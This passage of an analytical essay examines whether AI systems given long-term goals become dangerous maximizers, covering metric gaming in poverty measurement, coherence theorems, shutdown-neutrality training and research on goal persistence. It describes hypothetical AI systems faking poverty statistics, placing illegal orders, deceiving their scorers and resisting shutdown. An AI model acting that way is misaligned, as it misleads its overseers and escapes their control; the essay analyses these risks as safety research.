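| D | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.50 | $1.60 |
| E | $0.80 | $0.80 | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| Measured poverty rate | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |

A system that minimizes the poverty rate gives 20 cents to A and 40 cents each to B and C. The rate falls to 40%, but D and E, the two poorest people, get nothing. Helping them would leave the rate at 100%. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, explains that human policymakers also have no incentive to spend money on people who would still be below the line afterwards, if the headcount is all that matters.

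The trick doesn't help anyone, while the first option at least helps three people. Suppose the government estimates incomes from phone records, and its model adds 4 cents a day for each call a person receives in a week, because better-off people tend to receive more calls. If the system has a machine ring every phone ten times a week, everyone's estimated daily income rises by 40 cents and the estimated poverty rate falls to 40%, but nobody's actual income changes.

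Measuring the poverty gap instead fixes only part of this. The gap adds up how far each person falls below the line, so a dollar for E counts as much as a dollar for A. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, policies that aimed to reduce the gap gave poorer households at least as much support as less poor ones. They also cost no more than policies that aimed directly at the poverty rate, for the same cut in that rate. But the automated calls would also lower the measured gap, from $5.00 a day to $3.20 in the example, whereas spending the $1 honestly would lower it only to $4.00.

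A real model would use many features of a person's phone use, and a competent statistician would probably notice the calls. Still, official figures depend heavily on methods. bne IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily* (2025) reports that the World Bank's June 2025 revision added 125 million people to the count of the extremely poor. Our World in Data explains that the Bank had changed both the poverty line and the income data. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives a figure of 826 million for 2026, 15 million more than the Bank's current figure, though both use the $3 line. These revisions and estimates were honest, but a system with authority over surveys and definitions could quickly remove millions of people from the official count without improving their lives. National income has similar weaknesses. If two neighbours who look after each other's children for free started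 paying each other equal wages, measured GDP would rise, but neither would be richer.

A system scored on next quarter's poverty rate could use the same trick as one with a thirty-year target. Limiting the system's actions would help more than shortening its horizon. For instance, it could be allowed to recommend payments but not to contact phones or alter the data. A thirty-year target makes such limits harder to keep, because the more of the government the system controls, the better it does on that target.

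### Finding poor people from phone records

Togo's government used AI for a much smaller task. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, it wanted to send emergency cash to poor people but had no register of household incomes. Its latest census dated from 2011 and had no information about wealth. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped the government expand the cash programme, Novissi, into rural areas.

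They first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed a sample of phone users and trained a model to predict people's living standards from records of their phone use. The programme could afford to pay 29% of the people in those cantons, so it paid those the model ranked poorest.

The researchers tested the method by surveying 8,915 phone users in the same cantons. It still missed 53% of the poorest 29%, but the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59% and 78%, and choosing at random would have missed about 70%. The survey itself measured poverty roughly, using a score that captures about half of the variation in what people consume. When the model or the phone data were 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, which removed most of the advantage over choosing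 by location. People without access to a phone could not receive a payment.

A randomized trial then tested whether the cash helped. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports on 49,083 people who had qualified and registered. The researchers had randomly assigned 27,673 to get five monthly payments of $13 to $15.50 immediately, and the other 21,410 to get the same total later. A phone survey in May 2021 produced 9,511 usable responses. Among those who had been paid, food security was 0.06 standard deviations higher, mental health 0.07 higher and people's view of their own economic status 0.04 higher. These gains were small, as were the payments. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

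The trial compared people who had received cash with people who hadn't yet, and the model had selected both groups. The trial therefore shows that the cash helped, but it didn't test whether choosing recipients with the model did more good than choosing them another way. It also can't show any lasting effect on income, because the survey took place within two months of the last payment. The comparison group started receiving its money in June 2021, so any survey after that could compare only early payment with late payment.

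The researchers also tried to measure the programme's benefits from phone records instead of surveys, but the results differed considerably from the survey results. Their models could tell richer people from poorer ones but were much worse at estimating food security or mental health, which led to the mismatch. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact* adds that the payments slightly increased phone use. So if a system were scored on phone-based estimates, the score could miss much of the good it did and might credit it for extra calls.

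Other governments have used similar methods. According to Aiken and colleagues, the Democratic Republic of Congo used phone records to choose who received cash, and Nigeria used satellite-based poverty maps to choose urban areas for subsidies. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test in Afghanistan of whether phone records could identify households eligible for a government programme for the ultra-poor. Phone records did about as well as the usual survey measures, and combining the two did better. The combined model would rank a randomly chosen eligible household as poorer than a randomly chosen ineligible one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test measured accuracy and doesn't show whether anyone became less poor.

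*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* describes a project in Bangladesh to choose the 22,000 poorest households for payments of $300. Researchers surveyed 5,000 households, asked communities to rank their members by wealth and collected records from all the major phone companies. In data from Bangladesh and Togo, the traditional method, which scores households on things like their possessions, was the most accurate. Phone records gave better value when a programme had little money relative to the number of households it had to screen. The researchers estimate that the phone-based method would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

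Suppose a government has to screen a million households and each visit costs $4. The visits would use up 40% of a $10 million budget but only 1% of a $400 million budget. Phone-based targeting therefore matters most for small or hurried programmes like Togo's. A programme big enough to end extreme poverty could afford household visits, which are more accurate.

Each of these models produces a score from records, and people decide how much money to give and when to stop. None of the models has a goal about poverty. Their scores are enough to improve the targeting of aid, but the size of a $15 payment still limits how much it can help.

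### Growth and who gets the gains

If Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work, better targeting may look like a distraction. History gives this view some support, since growth did far more than aid to lift people out of poverty in East and South Asia. A household that earns a decent income doesn't need another payment next year. The World Bank calls growth a necessary condition for breaking the cycle of poverty.

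The Bank also says that growth is not enough, and its 2026 report treats jobs as central to ending poverty. Growth reached poor people in the past through jobs, which is a reason to worry about automation. If machines can do factory work more cheaply than people anywhere, a poor country loses the chance to grow by selling its labour, even if world output rises sharply. The gains would go first to whoever owns the machines. Amodei acknowledges this danger for countries that haven't yet industrialized, but offers no solution. His more hopeful example is the mobile phone, which spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without much help from charities. Markets can bring poor people cheap goods this way, as long as those people still earn money to buy them.

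Automation would make ending poverty more affordable. If world output grew tenfold, a transfer programme costing $304 billion would take 0.03% of it instead of 0.28%. But the programme is already affordable for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It would cost about 0.47% of their GDP, and they haven't chosen to pay it. Becoming ten times richer might make them more generous, but they haven't paid so far, which is some evidence that affordability isn't the main obstacle. Money alone also wouldn't reach people in the middle of a war. Mahler reports a projection that another 600 million people could fall into extreme poverty by 2050 if the poorest countries stay on their present course, and he names conflict and poor governance among the problems to tackle.

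Broad automation could help a great deal, especially where people are poor because they lack equipment, electricity or skilled workers. But transfers could lift nearly everyone above the poverty line at today's level of wealth without it, and automation wouldn't be enough without taxes, aid or jobs that pass on the gains. The systems running automated farms and factories could let governments decide how to share the output, though governments may decide badly.

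## Whether consistent choice makes a system a maximizer

Premise 3 of the pessimistic case is that pursuing outcomes over long periods amounts to maximizing. One argument for it comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The argument is that to be useful in something like the tuberculosis programme, a system must be hard to exploit, or anyone who traded with it could drain its budget; that a system nobody can exploit acts as if it maximizes expected utility; and that systems that maximize expected utility are dangerous, because they seek resources and resist shutdown.

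If this argument worked, there would be little point in designing bounded systems, because any system capable enough to be useful would be a dangerous maximizer, whatever its designers intended.

### The money pump

Suppose the ministry uses an AI system to choose among three drug suppliers. The system prefers supplier A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is more reliable, and C to A because C delivers faster. It will pay a $1,000 fee to swap its contract for one it prefers.

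The system starts with a contract from A and pays a broker $1,000 to swap it for one from C. It then pays $1,000 to swap C for B, and another $1,000 to swap B for A. It now has its original contract and $3,000 less. After a hundred rounds, it has lost $300,000.

This is a money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses similar examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, including a traveller who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides because of circular preferences among cities. He points out that any consistent ranking stops the pump. There are six ways to rank three suppliers without ties, and the ministry can't determine by logic alone which is right.

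The argument for premise 3 works only if every departure from expected utility leaves a system open to exploitation. Circular preferences are clearly a bad idea for a system that trades, but they are only one such departure.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem sets four conditions on a chooser's preferences:

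- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the chooser prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if the chooser prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

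By the theorem, preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function U for which the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The utility numbers come from the chooser's own preferences. In the earlier example, a ministry chooses between a drug that saves 10,000 people for certain and a vaccine with a 50% chance of saving 30,000. We can set the utility of saving 30,000 people at 1 and of saving nobody at 0. If the ministry considers a 60% chance of saving 30,000 exactly as good as saving 10,000 for certain, then saving 10,000 has a utility of 0.6. The vaccine has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the ministry picks the drug. A ministry that cared only about the average number of lives saved would put that chance at one in three instead of 60%, and would pick the vaccine. Both ministries maximize expected utility, because the theorem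 applies to any consistent preferences.

The theorem also doesn't mention exploitation, a point the philosopher Elliott Thornley emphasizes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI safety writers often say that "coherence theorems" show that a chooser who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only a chooser's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone and overlooked the assumption that preferences are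 complete.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion below the post. He offered a small theorem that if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, its preferences can't be circular. He noted that pricing every swap assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out circular preferences is far from showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. They ended up agreeing about what the theorems prove and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. The argument for premise 3 therefore still needs a separate reason to expect complete preferences.

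### A robot that only twitches

Suppose that useful systems do all act as if they maximize expected utility. It still wouldn't follow that they are dangerous. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah shows that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

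Any system maximizes some utility function, because we can define one that gives 1 at every step for whatever the system does and less for anything else. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches, which maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching. Nobody can exploit the robot because it never accepts a trade, and it doesn't seek money or try to stay switched on.

Unlike the first robot, one that planned ahead to maximize its lifetime number of twitches would have a reason to prevent breakdowns, and perhaps to stockpile spare parts. Someone who watched both robots for an hour might see no difference, and the same utility function could describe what both had done. The danger comes from planning towards future twitches, and a utility function can fit a system's behaviour whether or not the system plans that way.

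Shah expects goal-directed behaviour from most systems that contain an explicit utility function and choose actions to maximize it. Designers would need a fairly simple function to be able to write it down, and simple functions tend to describe goals. He also agrees that nobody would build an intelligent robot that only twitches, but this is a claim about what people build, and no theorem about preferences can establish it.

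### Rules about conduct

The twitching robot is useless, so it leaves open whether a useful system could be equally harmless. More practical examples come from utility functions that depend on what a system does as well as on the results. Suppose the ministry's buying system has three options:

| Option | Saving | Score if only savings count | Score if illegal orders count as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
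| Buy from an unlicensed factory | $5 million | 5 | −1 |
| Buy from a licensed factory | $2 million | 2 | 2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that counts only savings buys from the unlicensed factory, while one that also scores its own conduct gives up $3 million to buy from the licensed one. The second system still ranks all three options consistently and chooses the one it ranks highest, so a rule such as "make no illegal trade" is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

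If the rule is to minimize the number of illegal orders the system places over its lifetime, the system might place one today to prevent ten next year, or try to get the licensing law changed. A rule that applies only to the order the system is now considering gives it no reason to do either.

Uncertainty makes the rule harder to write. If each illegal order counts as a $100 million loss, a 1% chance of illegality costs only $1 million in expectation, and the system will take that risk for any larger saving. The designers could instead forbid any order to which the system assigns more than a 1% chance of being illegal. That rule is consistent too, but the system might keep its estimates low by asking suppliers few questions.

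Preferences can also cover only part of the world. A superhuman chess program that searches only legal moves passes up any win it could get by crashing its opponent's computer. This is consistent, because crashing the computer isn't among the options it compares. The same is true of a buying system that chooses only from approved orders.

### Leaving some options unranked

A chooser can also violate completeness without being easy to exploit. Thornley distinguishes indifference between two options from a "preferential gap" between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

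No utility function can represent that gap. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the person would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If their utilities differed, the person would have preferred one from the start.

One money pump is designed to exploit such gaps. Suppose a planning system has approval for a fully equipped children's ward. It has no preference between that ward and a fleet of mobile clinics, or between the clinics and a ward with $100,000 less equipment, but it prefers the full ward to the cheaper one. A broker offers the clinics in exchange for the full ward, and the system may accept because it doesn't prefer the ward. The broker then offers the cheaper ward in exchange for the clinics, and the system may accept again. If it does, it has swapped the full ward for the cheaper one.

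The planner's preferences allow these trades but don't require them. Thornley proposes a rule under which the planner never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the planner has given up A, it refuses A− and keeps the clinics. It doesn't consider the clinics worse than the full ward, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

The rule would cause trouble if the planner gave up the full ward and then found that every remaining option was worse. Thornley proves that this can't happen if the planner's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Such a planner would see that every path after the swap led to something worse than A, so it would keep A.

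Real planners don't know every future offer. The ministry's planner might swap the ward for the clinics, lose the clinics when a new law bans them, and have only the cheaper ward left. Thornley would blame that loss on the planner's ignorance, not its preferences. This seems fair, since a system with complete preferences could suffer the same loss. If the planner can always keep what it already has, it needs only a record of what it has turned down, not a prediction of future offers.

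Completeness also matters for the other three conditions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with a money-pump argument for each of the theorem's conditions. But as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. Without completeness, they don't show that an advanced system would have to meet those conditions either.

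### No preference about how long to run

Thornley has also proposed using preferential gaps to make AI systems easier to switch off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the proposal, which he calls "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens while the agent is running. Under POST, an agent can prefer one fifteen-year trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any fifteen-year trajectory and any one-year trajectory.

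Suppose such an agent has $10 million to spend on patients and could spend $1 million of it on guarding its off switch. If it buys the guard, it has $9 million for patients instead of $10 million, whether it is switched off after one year or runs for fifteen. The guard makes the longer run more likely, but the agent doesn't prefer the longer run, and at either length it would rather have the extra $1 million for patients. So it won't buy the guard, provided that it avoids options that are worse at every length.

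Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could produce agents like this. They used gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a board of squares. The agent could make the game longer by moving onto squares with buttons that postponed its shutdown. The researchers measured the agent's "neutrality", which was highest when it was equally likely to choose each available length, and its "usefulness", or how well it performed given the length it chose. If a short game offered at most 2 points and a long one 10, scoring 2 in the short game would count as perfect.

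Ordinary training would teach the agent to choose the longer game because it offers more points. Cullen and colleagues instead used a reward called DReST, which is smaller when the agent keeps choosing games of the same length. Agents trained this way scored close to the maximum on both neutrality and usefulness. The researchers conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

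These results show that an agent can learn to perform well at each length without favouring longer runs. But the agents were trained in tiny environments, and a language model that understood the purpose of the training might behave differently outside training. Choosing both lengths equally often is also only indirect evidence of an agent's preferences. Even if the method works in larger systems, it removes only the incentive to keep running. An agent with no preference between running for one year and running for fifteen would still have reason to gather money and computing power if they improved its results at both lengths.

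### What training and competition produce

Many people who worry about maximizers would accept most of these points and still worry, because they are concerned with which systems training and competition will produce, not which are logically possible. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that consistency creates pressure towards goal-directed systems, meaning systems that consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. This pressure could act through systems that reform themselves, designers who correct serious mistakes, or selection of the systems that succeed.

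Grace also answers the twitching robot example by arguing that even if some utility function fits everything a system does, the system may still be bad at getting what it actually cares about. The buying system that keeps paying to swap suppliers maximizes an odd function that rewards cycling between them. But if it is trying to save money, it is failing, and the ministry has a good reason to replace it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour, but that there may still be some pressure towards coherence.

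Training is an obvious source of this pressure. If developers reward a buying system for how much money it has left at the end of the year, training will discourage strategies that pay for a series of trades only to end up where they started. It will encourage whatever produces savings, including illegal orders that nobody notices. Results are also often easier to score than conduct. The ministry can measure savings within weeks, but a court may take years to decide whether an order was legal. The people scoring a very capable system might not notice that it had deceived them.

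This argument supports premise 3 much better than the theorem does, though developers can address it. They can have other AI models check each action against written rules during training, or use methods such as MONA, which replaces credit for later results with an overseer's judgement of each action. They could also train one system on results alone, then train a second to copy the first except where the first breaks the rules. That might roughly double the cost of training, and it wouldn't help if the first system were too dangerous to create.

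Customers have their own reasons to want systems that follow rules. The ministry would be responsible for its buying system's illegal orders, so it might pay more for a system that never placed any. This incentive is weaker when developers are racing one another or nobody can tell whether a system has followed the rules. The balance between these pressures will vary by task, so the general claim that useful systems must be maximizers is hard to defend.

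Pressure to avoid exploitation also has limits. Shah notes that a system might leave an inconsistency in place because fixing it isn't worthwhile. If the supplier's money pump cost the ministry $3,000 a year, the ministry might not bother to retrain its buying system. Or it could limit the system to one swap a year and leave its preferences alone. Training and competition also act only on choices that systems face, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions cover every possible lottery. A system could therefore be very hard to exploit in practice without meeting all four conditions.

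If a system meets the theorem's conditions, some utility function describes its preferences. That function could depend only on this quarter's deaths, on all future deaths, or on whether today's orders were legal. All three are consistent, so the theorem doesn't show whether a system that runs a fifteen-year programme will care about anything beyond its current task. That depends on what the system learns from training on long tasks.

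## Whether success at long tasks requires lasting goals

A fifteen-year tuberculosis programme will run into problems nobody planned for. A drug factory may close, or a strain may appear that the usual test can't detect. In 2023 Nate Soares argued that a system able to finish long tasks despite such surprises must behave as though it wants something. If he is right, developers who train systems on longer and longer tasks will produce goal-seeking systems whether or not they mean to, and premise 2 of the pessimistic case can be supported without a theorem about preferences.

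### Soares's argument

Language models in 2023 were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and they showed few signs of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. His argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system that wanders off towards a new target at each obstacle will rarely reach the one it started with.
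3. A system that reliably completes long tasks must therefore keep returning to some target, whatever gets in its way.
4. A system that keeps returning to a target "wants" it in a behavioural sense.

Soares uses "wanting" to describe what a system does, without making any claim about its feelings. In an example he adapts from Yudkowsky, nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to discuss its goals. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program has a little of it, because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

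Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. Similarly, a planner trained to keep clinics supplied with pills might learn to pursue high numbers in the stock database, because the two went together during training. Such a planner would treat anyone who tried to switch it off as another obstacle to get around.

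That last step needs a stronger conclusion than the four numbered steps provide. They support only the weak conclusion that a system must persist *within* a task to complete it. To resist replacement in general, or protect next year's results, a system needs a goal that *outlasts* the task. Suppose the ministry asks a planner to supply every clinic this quarter, and the planner finds another supplier when the factory closes. If only the weak conclusion holds, the planner stops once the quarter's deliveries arrive. If the strong conclusion holds, it goes on working to keep the clinics supplied, and it has a reason to object when the ministry wants to replace it. Its behaviour during the quarter would look the same in both cases.

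Persistence within a task can also be dangerous. A system planning deliveries might resist being switched off until the last one arrives. The distinction between this kind of persistence and lasting goals helps less as tasks get longer, since a single task could keep a system persistent for fifteen years.

### The argument applied to medicine

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the book's online supplement, they ask whether an AI system could cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist through setbacks. They answer "possibly", because some simple drug discoveries might be enough. They think a cure for cancer is more likely to require a system with a deep understanding of human biology, though they say it's hard to be sure. They argue that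 curing ageing would take a system that is dogged, strategic and goal-oriented.

This ordering partly answers Richard Ngo's question about why tasks should become dangerous at one level of difficulty rather than another, but it ranks three diseases without showing where the danger starts. Tuberculosis might be at the easy end, since doctors can already cure most cases and many of the remaining problems concern money and delivery. The ranking also assumes that one system does most of the work. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that tenacious people and institutions solve humanity's big scientific problems, but an institution can be tenacious even when most of its staff work ordinary hours.

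*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, gives reasons to expect flexible pursuit of goals to emerge gradually. A thermostat keeps a house within a range of temperatures, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. Some wasps are nearly as rigid. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, then go inside to look around. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches, and she started the routine again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp caught on after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. A beaver can probably do better, by noticing that rotten twigs break and looking for different ones. Each small gain in flexibility helps an animal survive, so evolution kept producing such gains.

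These examples support the weak conclusion well but the strong one less, because an animal has to manage its whole life without anyone to assign it tasks. Natural selection favored animals that left more descendants, and so favored drives that last a lifetime. Developers usually score an AI system on one task at a time, and afterwards someone else can decide what it does next. Still, if developers train the same system on thousands of tasks, it may learn some aim that helped with all of them.

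In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers won't settle for systems that take no initiative. When AI systems have acted a bit lazy, companies have retrained them to push harder. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that laziness would survive an increase in ability. Many people who seem lazy in daily life will grab every resource they can in a board game, which suggests that they lack opportunities rather than ambition. But the board game is also an example of a temporary goal, since players who buy up every property don't usually try to keep them after the game ends.

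The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, says the book implicitly assumes, with barely any argument, that nobody can soon build superhuman AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all. That objection doesn't affect Soares's behavioural definition, which would apply to the wandering blender whatever went on inside it. The review's complaint is harder to answer, because the definition covers both the board-game player and the lifelong property tycoon and so doesn't distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones.

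### Replies to Soares

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that language models could already, if asked, adjust their plans when obstacles appeared. He did not think this was the kind of wanting that makes AI dangerous. If a system pursues whatever goal its instructions give it, people can change the goal by changing the instructions. Arguments about danger depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, or to test for it. In his view, Soares had shown only that long tasks require a harmless kind of wanting, but drew conclusions about a harmful kind.

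Christiano's example was a system that could reliably tell people which action should produce the most of whatever they named. The ministry could ask its planner each morning which orders would most reduce tuberculosis deaths over fifteen years. If the ministry asked instead which orders would save the most money, the planner would answer just as well. Its answers would not show a preference for either outcome. The planner would predict the results of actions, and the ministry would supply the goal.

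Soares had already argued that no system can write out a whole research plan in advance, because each result changes what to do next. Another commenter saw no difficulty in that, since people can ask again whenever something new happens. Soares's earlier writing contains an answer, which is that if people keep feeding a system observations and carrying out steps they don't understand, the system is steering events, and calling it an adviser only makes them feel safer. This is a fair warning about advice that people can't judge, but it doesn't show that the adviser has a goal. A planner's order for 40,000 packs of a standard drug is easy to check, whereas a fifteen-year forecast of drug resistance isn't, so the ministry would take a much bigger risk by following the forecast blindly.

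A commenter trying to restate Soares's side distinguished the language model from the larger system that also includes the software and people acting on its advice. The model might have no goal about the world, but the larger system could still pursue a target very effectively, and competition would reward giving that system more freedom to act. The tuberculosis programme fits this description because the ministry holds the fifteen-year target. The arrangement is safe only while the ministry can still change the target or stop the programme.

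Soares's argument also seems to apply better to some kinds of work than others. One commenter accepted it for *steering*, which means responding to events until they go the right way, but doubted it for *design*. Engineers could write a specification for a rocket, have a system produce the design, build a prototype, see what the specification left out and try again. A system trained this way might occasionally produce designs that fooled people, but little in its training would encourage it to. The commenter expected Yudkowsky to reply that good design itself involves trying ideas, watching them fail and changing course. But that process can end when the design is finished. In the tuberculosis programme, the argument therefore applies more strongly to managing deliveries during a flood, which is steering, than to proposing a molecule, which is design.

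One of Soares's defenders thought that these replies changed the subject. He agreed that a system that wants only what its instructions tell it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want something. He preferred to establish that long tasks and wanting go together before arguing about whether people could see and control the wants. He also warned that heavy use of reinforcement learning might make the wants harder to see. His defence supports the weak conclusion, that long tasks involve wanting something, but leaves the strong one still to be argued.

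Christiano expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but he thought this tendency would grow with general competence, not with skill at long tasks in particular. In his view, a system that earns high reward across many kinds of task is particularly likely to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably goes with it. So a system that had only ever done ten-minute tasks, but thousands of kinds of them, might be more worrying than one that had learned to do a single kind of month-long task. Other commenters raised the separate question of whether short-term rewards are enough for long projects.

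Both sides drew on human goals. One commenter observed that many of her own wants come and go without her trying to preserve them, and compared them to a pie shop that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone replied that the owner probably opened the shop to earn money or provide for a family, and would still have those goals after it closed. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction, noting that an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is useful. A planner's search for a new supplier is like the pie shop. Nobody can tell from the search whether the planner also has a lasting goal, like the owner's wish to provide for a family, or only the ministry's instruction.

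The two camps also struggled to agree on a test. One sceptic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that beat a random bookshop novel half the time in blind comparisons. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems as "tool-like" as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do it. Another commenter objected that the two sides disagreed almost entirely about what "tool-like" meant, and that nobody knew how to measure it.

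### How long a task AI systems can now complete

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since Soares wrote. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calculates their time horizons from how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Across the systems released since 2024, the horizon doubled about every 89 days.

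The newest figures are much less certain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The 16 hours are the time a skilled person would need, and the system may finish much sooner. The system is also expected to succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, so the figure doesn't mean that the ministry could leave it unsupervised for two working days. If a project needed ten such tasks to succeed in a row, without retries, the system would complete it about once in a thousand tries.

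The horizon measures persistence only indirectly, since a system could do better on long tasks by making fewer mistakes. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and introduces simple tests of each. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which systems fix faults in real software. This result is preliminary, but it fits the weak conclusion. It doesn't show that adaptability causes the success, because better models tend to do better on most tests. None of these tests measures what a system would do after the task ended.

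### Whether failures look like a wrong goal

If long tasks gave AI systems lasting goals of their own, some of their failures should look purposeful. A system with the wrong goal would repeat the same kind of mistake because it served that goal, while a system that had lost track of its task would fail differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave systems the same tasks many times and measured which pattern their errors followed.

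They split each system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average result falls from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the system's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the system always fails in the same way, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose two planners each have to supply four clinics, but each misses one every time. Planner A always misses the same clinic, while planner B misses a random one.

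| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics supplied per run | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Bias² | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Total error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.75 |

Planner B supplies each clinic three times in four, so its average shortfall at each is 0.25, which gives a squared bias of 0.0625. The rest of its error is variance. The planners do equally well, but only planner A behaves as though it were trying to deprive one of the clinics. Hägele and colleagues applied the same calculation to software tasks, using a program's automatic tests in place of the clinics.

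They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about safety. They normally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the systems reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so difficulty could explain the result. To check, the researchers compared the longer half of attempts at the same question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were still considerably more incoherent, although about as many of them were correct. Difficulty therefore isn't the whole explanation, but this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the incoherence. A system may reason for longer because it has already become confused.

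As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

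Hägele and colleagues predict from this that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is evidence against the strong conclusion, at least for the systems they tested. But it is weaker than it first appears, because Soares also expected systems that were bad at long tasks to wander, and his claim is about the runs that succeed. On easy questions, where the larger models succeeded more often, the remaining errors became more consistent as model size increased. As systems improve and today's hard tasks become easy, errors on those tasks may also become more consistent.

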